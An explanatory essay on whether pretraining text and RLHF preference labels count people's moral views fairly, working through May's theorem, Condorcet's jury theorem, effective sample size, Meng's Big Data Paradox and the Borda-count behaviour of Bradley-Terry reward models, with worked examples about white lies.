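# Do training text and preference labels count people's moral views fairly?

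## What a fair count of moral opinion would require

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in people's moral views from two sources. One is the pretraining corpus, the large body of text, mostly web pages, from which a model first learns to predict the next word. The other is a collection of preference labels, which are records that a person or a model judged one answer better than another. On a question such as whether it is wrong to lie to spare someone's feelings, one view will probably appear more often than its rival in each source. Whether those frequencies amount to a fair count of moral opinion depends on what a fair count would involve and why anyone would want one.

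### How opinions get into a model

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next word in a text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence that begins "Instead of turning left, she turned" and might continue with "right", "around" or "back". The model's predictions are close to random at first. Training adjusts its parameters, the many numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. The predictions improve over millions of sentences.

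Pretraining tracks the share of text that expresses a moral view, meaning the fraction of documents or words, rather than the share of people who hold it. Nobody sets out to make this count; it results from training the model to predict text. Suppose 1,000 passages in a corpus open with the words "Telling a white lie to spare a friend's feelings is", and that 600 of them continue with "kind" and 400 with "wrong". The usual penalty for bad predictions is lowest when the model gives the two words probabilities of 60% and 40%, so training pushes it towards those figures. The calculation is the same whether the 600 passages come from 600 people or from one. Real passages are never this uniform, and the finished assistant may not talk the way the corpus does.

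The corpus also differs from the body of text that people have written. OpenAI's listed sources include public pages, forums and blogs, data from partner organisations, material from users and human trainers, and a growing amount of synthetic data, which is text that models generate. Anthropic described a similar mix in September 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Both companies also filter the material and remove duplicates, so their choices affect how often each opinion appears.

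Post-training is the later stage that turns this text predictor into an assistant, using example answers and preference labels. Developers rely on human judgments here because, as the RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* points out, many goals are easy to judge and hard to write down as an exact formula. Most people can tell which of two backflips is better without being able to define a good backflip. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has four steps in the account that Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, gives of it:

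1. Labellers, people who give preference labels, usually for pay, rank several answers to the same prompt.
2. If more than one labeller judged the same answers, the developer combines their verdicts, for instance by majority.
3. The developer fits a reward model to the results. This is a separate model that can score any answer, including answers no labeller ever saw.
4. Further training adjusts the assistant so that it produces answers with higher scores.

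Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the assistant on the labels directly.

Suppose a user asks whether to tell their sister that the sweater she knitted is lovely when it isn't. One candidate answer recommends the fib, and the other recommends telling the truth tactfully. If most labellers choose the fib, the reward model will tend to score similar answers higher, and the preference can extend to questions about birthday presents, bad poems and haircuts.

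Human labellers do not decide everything, though. In a method called constitutional AI, a language model compares the answers using written principles. Coyne observes that such a model draws on its pretraining to interpret the words in those principles, so the share of training text expressing each view can influence the result a second time. A developer can also take its own position. Anthropic uses crowd workers for what it calls preference selection, but it also trains its models towards a written constitution, in which it asks for high standards of honesty. Those standards bear on white lies however the labellers vote.

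### Five conditions

A fair poll on white lies would have to meet at least five conditions, and both training text and preference labels could fail all of them.

A fair count of moral opinion would have to cover everyone concerned. Training text omits people who never write in public and much of what people say on password-protected sites. Preference labels omit everyone the developer or its contractors did not recruit.

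A fair count would have to count each person once. A blogger who writes about a moral question every week could fill hundreds of pages of a corpus, while someone with the opposite view leaves a single comment. Similarly, a labeller who completes ten thousand comparisons could outweigh one who stops after fifty.

The statements would have to express what their authors believe. A novelist may give a character they despise a speech defending lying, and the speech enters the corpus like any other text. A labeller may pick the answer the employer seems to want, especially if the employer checks the labels against its own.

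A fair count would require people to reach their views independently, but authors often repeat what they have just read. If labellers all study the same worked examples before they start, or settle hard cases together in a chat room, ten labels carry less information than ten separate judgments would.

A fair count would also require everyone to answer the same question. One author who calls white lies wrong may be thinking of a doctor and a dying patient, while another who defends them may be thinking of a dinner party. The problem is worse for labels, because a labeller asked which answer is better may be responding to its tone or length, with no view on lying. Coyne shows how much the wording of the instructions matters. A labeller asked "Which best fits company policy?" has to guess about the employer, and one asked "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" has to guess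 about the public. Other wordings call for the labeller's own judgment or for a decision about what the system should be able to say. An instruction to make sure that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" doesn't specify which of these the labeller should give. The resulting labels may mix several kinds of answer, and no later calculation can reliably separate them.

Meeting one condition does not make up for failing another. A perfectly representative panel with one label per person would still be a poor guide to moral opinion if its members were all guessing what the company wanted to hear.

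### What it means for each person to count once

The demand that each person count once can be stated exactly in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual votes or preferences into collective decisions. The mathematician Kenneth May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, characterised majority rule by a short set of requirements. The philosopher Christian List, in *Social Choice Theory*, presents the result as follows.

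There are *n* people and two options. Person *i* casts a vote *v*ᵢ, which is 1 for "white lies are wrong" and −1 for "white lies are not wrong". A rule *f* takes the whole list of votes and returns 1, −1, or 0 for a tie. May placed four requirements on *f*:

- **Universal domain:** the rule must work for every possible list of votes.
- **Anonymity:** if the same votes are shuffled among the voters, the result stays the same.
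- **Neutrality:** if every voter switches sides, the result switches too.
- **Positive responsiveness:** if some voters move towards an option and nobody else moves, the result never shifts away from that option, and a tie breaks in its favour.

Majority rule satisfies all four requirements, and May proved that no other rule does. Anonymity expresses "each counts once", since the result may depend on how many people hold a view but not on who they are. List notes that a weighted majority rule with unequal weights violates anonymity.

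Suppose Ana writes three posts saying that white lies are wrong, while Ben and Carl write one each saying that they aren't. Then 60% of the posts condemn white lies. If Ana and Ben traded opinions, that share would fall to 20%, even though one person in three would still condemn them. An anonymous count of people, which ignores who holds which view, would report one third both times. Counting posts is anonymous only in the sense that it treats all posts alike.

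May's theorem has three limits here. Its rule picks a winner, while a model trained on text can reproduce a proportion, so anonymity carries over to the corpus more naturally than majority rule does. The uniqueness result also covers only two options. With more than two, preference training can behave like a different voting rule, the Borda count, which scores each option by how many others each voter ranks below it, summed over voters. Most important, the theorem takes the list of voters as given. A rule can be anonymous among the people on the list and still fail to count those left off it, so coverage must be a separate condition.

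### Majorities as evidence

One reason to care about the count is that many people's opinions may be a better guide to the right answer than one person's. The classic argument is the jury theorem, which the French philosopher and mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them correct, and rests on two assumptions. The first, competence, is that every voter has the same probability *p*, greater than one half, of choosing the correct answer. The second, independence, is that whether one voter is right has no statistical bearing on whether another is, given which answer is correct. If both assumptions hold and the number of voters *n* is odd and greater than one, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as *n* grows.

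The probability of a correct majority is the sum, over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, of

C(*n*, *k*) · *p*ᵏ · (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. If each voter is right 60% of the time, three voters produce a correct majority about 65% of the time, nine voters about 73%, and 101 voters about 98%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth: with enough tosses, the bias shows. The same arithmetic also works in reverse. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

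List points out that Condorcet also assumed that voters report their real judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the infallibility of very large groups as untenable, because voters share evidence, language and habits of thought, and when the shared evidence is misleading, many of them go wrong together. Versions of the theorem with weaker assumptions still support the more modest idea that larger groups tend to do better. Correlated and unequal votes reduce how much a large count of text can add.

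The epistemic reason assumes that there is a correct answer about white lies, but it does not require moral truths to exist independently of human attitudes, which is a long-disputed claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a jury theorem needs only some fact that makes an answer correct and that does not depend on the voting procedure itself. Constructivists, who hold that people in some sense make moral facts, can point to such a fact if people made it before the vote.

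One such fact might be what people would sincerely endorse if they knew the relevant facts and had time to think. Condorcet's *p* would then be the probability that a person's current opinion matches what the group would endorse under those conditions. This probability may well exceed one half for opinions about white lies, but it could fall below one half where most people hold a prejudice they would drop on reflection. In those cases, counting more people would make the majority more likely to be wrong.

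Someone who thinks moral statements only express attitudes can still use a count as evidence of what those attitudes are. Coyne distinguishes this use of labels, as evidence of a community's beliefs or preferences, from their use as evidence about some further fact. If labellers are estimating a fact, their disagreement is largely error, and it can make sense to keep only the majority's answer. But when the aim is to learn what a community thinks, a 60 to 40 split is the finding, and a developer who records only the majority's answer loses most of it.

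### Equal claims

The other reason is fairness. People will live with assistants that give advice about honesty, and on this view each person has an equal claim to a say in that advice, whether or not their opinions are any good. Coyne calls the corresponding role of labellers "authority", meaning that their judgments give the developer a reason to act because they represent the public. A lone labeller doesn't have this standing, but a random and representative group might, like a small legislature, if the developer also agrees to be bound by its judgments.

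Not every developer wants to count public opinion. In another role that Coyne describes, labellers extend the developer's own preferences to cases that its staff have no time to judge. The developer may then overrule any label it disagrees with, since the labels aren't a count of public opinion. This becomes a problem when a company uses labellers this way but describes the result as the public's judgment.

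The epistemic reason and the fairness reason often support the same conclusion, but they depend on different conditions. Independence matters a great deal when opinions are treated as evidence, but much less for fairness, since a woman who took her view of white lies from her mother has as strong a claim to be heard as one who worked it out alone. Coverage matters more for fairness than for accuracy. If the assumptions held, 101 competent and independent voters would give a reliable answer to a factual question, and leaving out everybody else would reduce accuracy only slightly, but the people left out could still complain of unfair treatment.

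They can also conflict over whether votes should be equal. List notes that if voters' reliability is known and differs, the most accurate rule weights each vote in proportion to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that the voter is right. A person who is right 90% of the time then gets more than five times the weight of one who is right 60% of the time. There is no agreed way to measure *p* on moral questions, and people also dispute whether equal votes are the right standard.

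## Theory: what unequal and repeated voices do to a count of text

Giving more reliable voters more weight can make a vote more accurate. In a pretraining corpus, a person's weight depends instead on how much they wrote and how many copies of it the corpus contains. We can use elementary statistics to work out how far such weights can move a count away from one vote per person, and how they affect the jury theorem.

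### Why a model learns the frequencies of its text

The usual penalty in pretraining is cross-entropy, which is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its text. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the word that came next, so the penalty is close to zero when that probability is near 1 and very large when it is near 0.

Suppose a fraction *q* of the passages that share an opening continue with "wrong", the rest continue with "kind", and the model gives "wrong" the probability *p*. Its average penalty is

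−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

The slope of this expression, −*q*/*p* + (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), is zero only at *p* = *q*, where the penalty is lowest. If 40% of the passages continue with "wrong", the average penalty per passage, using natural logarithms, is 0.673 for a model that predicts 40%, 0.693 for one that predicts an even split, and 0.984 for one that predicts 10%. Since *q* is the share of passages, a model that predicted the true share of people who hold the view would have a higher average penalty whenever the two shares differed.

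Real models depart from this simple result, partly because the match holds for each context separately. Say 7,000 posts about some act come from a parenting forum where 85% call it wrong, and 3,000 come from a philosophy forum where 24% do. About 67% of all the posts call it wrong, but a model does better by predicting 85% after text that resembles the parenting forum and 24% after text that resembles the philosophy forum. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) gives some evidence that documents differ in this way. It examined annotated news articles in which about 2% of the events mentioned had certainly not happened. Two such mentions came from the same article about twice as often as chance would predict, so a model can predict better by using the kind of article. Moral views probably cluster by site much more strongly. The share across the whole corpus should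 then matter most for a question with few clues about its source.

Models also generalise, because they can't memorise every passage and must find patterns that cover many. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) used corpora in which each problem appears twice, once with the correct answer and once with a corrupted one. A model that only matched frequencies would prefer the correct answer only half the time, yet models trained on contradictory text tend to prefer it. The suggested reason is that correct answers follow a rule the model can learn, while scattered errors follow none and are harder to learn. By the same reasoning, a model would also learn a coherent system of false answers. Rival moral views are usually coherent, each with its own principles, so this mechanism gives little reason to expect training to favour the better-supported or the more popular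 view.

Frequency still matters a good deal. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of research on earlier models, reports that these models answered a factual question better when their training text contained more documents related to it, and worse after researchers removed those documents. This evidence is about facts, and frequency may affect moral views differently.

Post-training changes the probabilities again, and the setting that controls how a product picks its words can change them further. One common value of that setting squares each probability and rescales the results, which turns a two-to-one split into four to one. Corpus frequencies are therefore a starting point for what an assistant says about an act.

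### When a share of text equals a share of people

Let *w*ᵢ be how much person *i* wrote, in posts or in words, and let *x*ᵢ be 1 if person *i* expresses the view in question and 0 otherwise. The share of text for that view is

*S* = Σ*w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ / Σ*w*ᵢ

Write *x̄* for the share of people who express the view and *w̄* for the average amount a person wrote. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the number of people leaves the average of *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ over *w̄*. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

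*S* = *x̄* + Cov(*w*, *x*) / *w̄*

The covariance is positive when people with the view write more, on average, than people without it. The share of text equals the share of people only when the covariance is zero, meaning that how much people write is uncorrelated with whether they hold the view. This can hold even when people write unequal amounts. Ten bloggers could write half a corpus without shifting *S*, provided their opinions split in the same proportions as everyone else's.

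Suppose 1,000 people have a view about some act, and 400 of them call it wrong. A hundred of the 1,000 write 90 posts each, and 70 of these prolific posters call the act wrong. The other 900 people write 1,000 posts in total, split evenly among them. The 70 prolific critics then write 6,300 posts, and the other 330 critics write about 367. Together they write about 6,667 of the 10,000 posts, so a view held by 40% of the people accounts for about 67% of the posts.

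Now suppose one occasional poster has written an essay defending the act, and other sites copy it 5,000 times. Nobody has changed their mind or written anything new. The corpus grows to 15,000 posts while the same 6,667 condemn the act, so the share of posts condemning it falls to about 44%.

The 44% is closer to the truth than the 67% was, but only by luck. If the copied essay had condemned the act, the share would have risen to about 78%.

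### How many voters the text is worth

The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave a standard way to measure how much unequal weights cost. The effective number of voters is

*n*ₑ = (Σ*w*ᵢ)² / Σ*w*ᵢ²

The effective number is the number of equally weighted people whose average would be as precise as the weighted one. It equals the real number of people when all the weights are the same, and 1 when one person has all the weight. In the example, the effective number for the 10,000 posts is 100,000,000 / 811,111, or about 123. After the copying, the essay's author has a weight of about 5,001. The square of that weight makes up nearly all of the denominator, so the effective number drops to about 9.

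| | Share of text calling the act wrong | Effective number of voters |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone writes one post | 40% | 1,000 |
| 100 people write 90 posts each | about 67% | about 123 |
| The same, plus 5,000 copies of one essay | about 44% | about 9 |

The formula comes from treating each person's opinion as an independent draw, with the same probability *p* of calling the act wrong regardless of how much they wrote. The variance of *S* would then be *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*ₑ. If *p* were 40%, the share of text would typically differ from *p* by about 1.5 percentage points with 1,000 equal voters, 4.4 points with an effective number of 123, and 17 points with an effective number of 9.

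In the example, the uncopied text misses by almost 27 points, six times the typical miss for its effective number and too much to plausibly blame on chance in who happened to be prolific. The gap arises because the prolific posters lean heavily one way. Kish's number measures precision and doesn't reflect this bias, since *x*ᵢ appears nowhere in the formula. If every weight stays the same and only the number of critics among the hundred prolific posters changes, the effective number remains 123. But the share of text calling the act wrong is about 4% if none of them are critics, exactly 40% if 40 are, and about 93% if all of them are.

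Calculating the effective number also requires knowing who wrote each post. An analyst who mistook the 5,000 copies for posts by 5,000 different people would get about 276, more than double the figure before the copying, when the correct answer is 9.

### Why more text need not help

Everyone in that example wrote something. On most moral questions most people write nothing, and a large corpus can look like an answer to the problem because it takes in so many of the people who do. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng found an exact expression for what goes wrong. If a dataset records a fraction *f* of a population, then, as Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed,

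sample average − population average = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

Here *ρ* is the correlation, across the whole population, between holding the view and being in the dataset. Meng calls it the data defect correlation. The middle factor depends only on the share of the population in the dataset. The last factor, *σ*, is the standard deviation of opinion in the population, which is largest, at 0.5, when people split evenly.

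The derivation resembles the one for the share of text. Let *R* be 1 for people in the dataset and 0 for everyone else. The error equals Cov(*R*, *x*)/*f*, and writing the covariance as the correlation times the two standard deviations gives the identity. Because this is algebra, it holds for any dataset, however people entered it, as long as each person's view is recorded correctly.

Random sampling keeps *ρ* at around one over the square root of the population size, but nothing keeps it that small when people select themselves. Meng estimated from a large online survey that *ρ* for Donald Trump's supporters in the 2016 US presidential election was about −0.005, meaning that they were very slightly less likely than other people to report their preference. Meng then imagined pooling enough polls to cover 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people. The error would be 0.005 × √99 × 0.5,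 or roughly 2.5 percentage points, which is the typical error of a simple random sample of 400 people. Anyone who treated the 2.3 million responses as a random sample would claim a margin of error below a tenth of a percentage point.

A moral question works the same way. Suppose a country has 10 million adults, and 4 million of them call an act wrong. If 1.5% of those 4 million write about it online, compared with 1% of the other 6 million, there are 60,000 writers on each side. A view held by 40% of adults is then held by half the writers. The correlation *ρ* is only about 0.02, but the ten-point error is typical of a random sample of 24 people.

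If ten times as many people on each side write, there are 600,000 writers per side and the split is still even. The middle factor in Meng's identity falls from 9.1 to 2.7, but *ρ* rises from 0.022 to 0.075, so the error stays the same. The margin of error that a naive analyst would report shrinks from about 0.3 points to 0.1, so the analyst becomes more confident in the same wrong number. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

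More data reduces the error if the correlation *ρ* stays fixed, but the gain can be small. Meng calculates that when *ρ* is 0.05, a dataset covering half of all eligible US voters, about 115 million people, would give no more accurate an estimate than a random sample of 400.

Later cases fit the pattern. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found that a poll for the 2024 US presidential election had larger errors in predicting Trump's vote in states where its sample was larger. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) found that a very large survey run through Facebook gave a more biased estimate of how many US adults had received a first COVID-19 vaccine dose than a small probability survey did. The same paper argues that such surveys can still help with comparisons, and this may also be true of text. If a corpus always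 overstated opposition to an act by ten percentage points, it would still show whether opposition was growing.

*Big data, big problems* (2021) argues that Meng's correlation leaves out every source of survey error except biased sampling, and that no single number can show whether a survey suits every purpose. The objection applies to text because a passage may not express what its author believes. Meng's identity takes the recorded opinions as given, so it does not account for sarcasm or propaganda.

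Meng also gives a version for datasets that weight people unequally, in which the middle factor becomes √((1 − *f* + CV²)/*f*). CV is the standard deviation of the weights among recorded people divided by the mean weight. *ρ* becomes the correlation between opinion and weight, with a weight of zero for anyone the dataset misses. In the example of 1,000 people, everyone wrote something, so *f* is 1 and the middle factor equals CV, about 2.67. The correlation between opinion and output is about 0.20, and *σ* is about 0.49. The product of these three factors is the 27 points by which the text overstated the critics' share.

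Meng could estimate *ρ* for an election because officials later counted the votes. A corpus contains no direct information about the people it missed, so estimating this correlation requires an outside benchmark, such as a good random survey.

### What copying and influence do to the jury theorem

A count can also be evidence of which answer is right. Condorcet's jury theorem supports that use when voters are independent and each is right more often than not. Even when both assumptions hold, unequal weights can make the majority less reliable. Suppose each of the 1,000 people in the example has an independent 60% chance of being right about the act, instead of a fixed opinion. With one vote each, the majority is almost certain to be right. Under the unequal posting, the majority of the text is right about 99% of the time.

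After the copying, the majority of the 15,000 posts is right about 60% of the time, no more often than one randomly chosen person. The copied essay makes up a third of the text. The rest splits roughly 60 to 40 in favour of the right answer, a lead too small to outweigh the essay if its author is wrong.

Giving some voices more weight helps if the weights track good judgment. According to *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021), an arbitrary sequence of independent voters almost never satisfies the theorem's large-group guarantee, because nothing ensures that the voters are competent. The guarantee is almost certain to hold if the weights correlate well enough with voters' rationality and everyone keeps some minimum weight. It is an open question whether people who post a lot about morality are better judges of it, and being widely copied seems an even weaker sign of good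 judgment.

The theorem can still hold when people influence one another only a little. Krishna Ladha proved in 1992 that a majority's chance of being right still approaches certainty as the group grows, if the average covariance between voters is small enough. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato 2017) extends this to many voting rules. The result holds if the average covariance shrinks towards zero as the population grows, and Pivato shows that this can happen in social networks that are not too densely connected. Families that discuss white lies only among themselves would meet the condition, because each person's opinion depends on only a handful of others out of millions. In Pivato's model, the result also holds when the whole population discusses a question together, provided nobody has too much influence.

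Contagion can be more damaging. In a Pólya urn model, each opinion drawn goes back with an extra copy, so opinions people have already voiced become more likely to be voiced again. If the urn starts with three right opinions and two wrong ones, and gains one copy after each draw, any single voter is right 60% of the time. The majority of an enormous group is right only about 69% of the time, because early errors make later ones more likely. The group still beats the individual, as Pivato notes of such models in general, but adding voters never brings it close to certainty. Reposting on social media looks more like this urn than like a set of separate families.

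An opinion leader is another source of dependence. In Boland, Proschan and Tong's 1989 model, each voter copies a leader's opinion with probability *π* and otherwise judges alone. For white lies, the leader might be an advice columnist whom everyone reads. Suppose the columnist and the voters would each be right 60% of the time on their own. When the columnist is wrong, a voter is right only by ignoring the column and judging correctly, which happens with probability 0.6 × (1 − *π*). If *π* exceeds one sixth, this falls below one half, and a very large electorate is wrong whenever the columnist is. If voters copy the columnist one time in five, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 74% of the time, compared with 98% for independent voters. Enlarging the group to 10,001 lowers the majority's accuracy to 60%.

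A small correlation between votes is enough to do this damage. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) showed that when the leader and the voters are equally competent, the correlation between any two votes is *π*². At the threshold of one sixth, the correlation is therefore 1/36, or less than 0.03, which a researcher comparing pairs of people could easily dismiss. Below the threshold, the majority still becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows, even though the covariance never shrinks, so Pivato's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

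Pairwise correlations alone don't determine how likely a majority is to be correct, either. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) cites work by Serguei Kaniovski in which electorates with identical pairwise correlations have very different chances of a correct majority. It also credits Ladha with showing that negative dependence between groups can make a correct majority more likely, because the groups' errors then tend to offset one another.

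In *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (1994), the philosopher David Estlund argued that voters can follow a leader without breaking the independence the theorem requires, which concerns only whether voters are correct. In his example, a leader is right 80% of the time, and two voters each agree with the leader 60% of the time and are right 60% of the time. Both voters are right in 36% of cases, exactly what independence predicts. Estlund compares them with voters who do not defer to the leader and are right 55% of the time. Deference has made the voters more competent, and if the same independence held among 101 of them, the chance of a correct majority would rise from about 84% to about 98%.

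The example depends on an unusual pattern, though. The two voters always agree when the leader is wrong, and disagree more often than chance would predict when the leader is right. When people decide separately whether to copy a fallible leader, their votes are correlated and don't follow this pattern. Estlund's argument shows that deference can be harmless, but it gives little reason to think that widely shared posts are usually harmless. *Are good leaders truly good?* (*Analysis*, 2023) shows that the jury theorem can fail even when the leader's opinions are reliable.

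Shared evidence can mislead even voters who never communicate. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) give an example in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* in which half of all questions are easy and half are difficult. Each voter is right 99% of the time on easy questions and 49% of the time on difficult ones, or 74% overall. A very large group gets the easy questions right and the difficult ones wrong, so it is right only half the time, less often than a single voter.

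The theorem's two assumptions, that people judge independently and that each is more likely to be right than wrong, are hard to satisfy together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that judgments become independent only once all their common causes, such as shared evidence and shared concepts, are held fixed. But fixing those causes means considering one particular question in one particular setting, where most people may well be wrong.

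Dietrich and Spiekermann's own theorem therefore assumes less. It assumes that people are equally competent and that their judgments are independent once the question and its circumstances are fixed. It also assumes that questions on which their competence is above one half by any given amount are at least as likely as questions on which it is below one half by the same amount. Larger groups then do at least as well as smaller ones, but as groups grow, their reliability approaches the proportion of easy questions, where competence is above one half, plus half the proportion of borderline questions, where it is exactly one half. If 80% of questions are easy and the rest are difficult, with competence below one half, an enormous group is right about 80% of the time.

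For moral text, a difficult question is one on which upbringing or custom misleads most writers. Adding posts from more people with the same upbringing would only make it more likely that the majority is wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that deliberation and education matter more than the classical theorem suggests, because both can improve people's judgment on questions that a larger crowd would still get wrong.

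## Theory: the voting rule inside preference training

Preference labels are more like votes than posts are, since each one records a choice between two answers. A developer still has to turn those choices into one score per answer, and the usual method amounts to a particular voting rule. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that this is true even when the designers meant to stay neutral about how to combine opinions.

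### From pairs to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It gives each answer a score *r* and assumes that

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = exp(*r*ₐ) / (exp(*r*ₐ) + exp(*r*_b))

How often people choose each answer depends only on the gap between the two scores. When the gap is 0, they choose each answer half the time. When it is 1, they choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and when it is 2, 88%.

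The developer pools everyone's comparisons and fits the scores by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that maximise the product of the probabilities the formula gives to the labels people chose. This is the same as minimising the cross-entropy penalty used in pretraining, and with only two answers it likewise makes the fitted probability match the share of labels. If 60 of 100 labels prefer a white lie to the tactful truth, the fitted gap between the two scores is log(60/40), or about 0.41, and the formula returns 60%.

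With three or more answers, the scores usually can't match every pair at once. At the best fit, the number of wins the formula predicts for each answer equals the number it actually had. (The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to *r*ₐ is the actual wins minus the predicted wins, and it is zero at the maximum.) An answer with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every rival, so if every pair comes up equally often, it also has more total wins. Ranking answers by score is then the same as ranking them by total wins, which is the Borda count.

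Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for reward models, assuming that the data are unlimited, the pairs are drawn uniformly at random, and the reward model can give any answer any score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the balance condition to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

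### A majority's first choice can lose

Suppose a user asks what to tell the sister who knitted an ugly sweater, and there are three candidate answers:

- **A:** tell her it's lovely.
- **B:** praise the work she put in and leave it there.
- **C:** tell her it's ugly.

Of the labellers, 60% rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda score | Fitted score (C set to 0) |
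|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 | 0 |

A majority ranks A first, and A beats each rival 60 to 40, but B gets the highest score. The fitted formula predicts that people will choose B over A 58% of the time, although 60% of them chose A. B's score rises because everyone prefers it to C, even though nobody ranked C first. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give the same example with five people choosing a favourite colour, and call the outcome counterintuitive.

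It isn't obviously unfair, though. The Borda count treats all voters alike, so it satisfies May's anonymity condition, as majority rule does. Nobody ranks B last, while 40% of people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues say Borda favours broadly acceptable answers over those supported by a narrow majority, and they report the standard complaint that it rewards bland ones. Either outcome is consistent with giving each person one vote. But if a company used this method and told the public that its assistant gives the majority's preferred answer, that claim would sometimes be false.

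Later training can widen a small lead. In an idealised version, the assistant's final probability for an answer is proportional to its starting probability times exp(*βr*), where a larger *β* lets training move further from the starting model. If the three answers start out equally likely, B ends up with 51% and A with 38% when *β* is 1, compared with 82% and 18% when *β* is 5. The starting probabilities come partly from pretraining, so shares of text also affect the result. According to *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences*, keeping the assistant close to its starting model does not fix the Borda count's failures to meet standard voting requirements.

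### What the scores leave out

A comparison shows which answer someone prefers but not how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the reward model learns to score that information low. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but may keep poorer students from going to college. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any method that learns only from such comparisons will fail, for some populations, to rank answers by their average value to people. People dispute whether answers should be ranked this way, since weighting by intensity gives more power to those with extreme preferences.

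The reward model also has no information about who gave a label or what question they were answering. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a public dataset from Anthropic in which half the labels recorded which answer was more helpful and half recorded which was more harmless. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a reward model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52% of the time, and one trained on the harmlessness labels did so 4% of the time. The model trained on both did so 25% of the time, a compromise that matched neither set of labeling instructions.

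### One vote per comparison

So far each person has had equal weight, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) write the quantity that training minimises as a sum over every comparison made by every labeller, so someone who makes three times as many comparisons contributes three times as many terms.

For any pair of answers, the reward model is therefore trained to match a win rate given by the formula for the share of text, with comparisons in place of posts. Suppose six labellers favour the white lie and complete 100 comparisons each, while four favour the tactful truth and complete 300 each. Then 60% of the labellers but only 33% of the labels favour the white lie, so it gets the lower score. The effective number of labellers is only about 7.7, out of ten.

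The theorems often assume that this problem doesn't arise. For instance, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) defines the pooled win rate as an equal average over labellers. That describes real training only if the developer divides the work equally among labellers or reweights the labels afterwards. The balance must also hold for each question, because equal totals across the whole dataset don't help if one labeller handles most of the prompts about lying.

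A labeller's influence can also depend on how many answers each task asks them to rank. OpenAI has described asking labellers to rank between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking four answers produces 6 pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine produces 36. Unless the developer gives each ranking the same total weight, a labeller who ranks nine answers has six times the influence per task of one who ranks four.

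### Which pairs people see

The Borda result requires that every pair be compared equally often, but real comparisons are sparse and uneven. In the sweater example, A and B tie if labellers compare them exactly twice as often as they compare either with C. If they compare A and B more often than that, A comes first. The developer's choice of pairs can therefore change the winner even when everyone's preferences stay the same.

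Halpern and colleagues also point out that a reward model must score answers nobody compared, to prompts nobody saw, for users who gave no labels. An ordinary election doesn't require this. Dai and Fleisig (2024) argue in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that such differences affect how classical voting theorems apply to preference training.

### When each pair has one labeller

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the sweater example. They assume that exactly one labeller judges each pair of answers, since paying a second would double the cost, and that the reward model can give any answer any score. Every recorded win rate is then 0 or 1. They prove that training satisfies two requirements:

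- **Condorcet consistency:** an answer that beats every other answer by majority gets the top score.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if the majority verdicts on all the pairs fit together into one ranking, the scores reproduce that ranking.

The proof is sound, but each pair has only one labeller, so the "majority" is that person's verdict. Suppose the developer picks a labeller at random for each of the three pairs in the sweater example. Both requirements hold throughout, but A, which most people rank first, wins both of its comparisons only 36% of the time. B wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, and in the remaining 24% of cases the verdicts form a cycle and all three answers tie. The theorem's guarantee applies to the majority of recorded verdicts, which on any one prompt can differ from the majority of people. Across thousands of similar prompts, a reward model probably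 averages many such verdicts, which would move the result back towards Borda.
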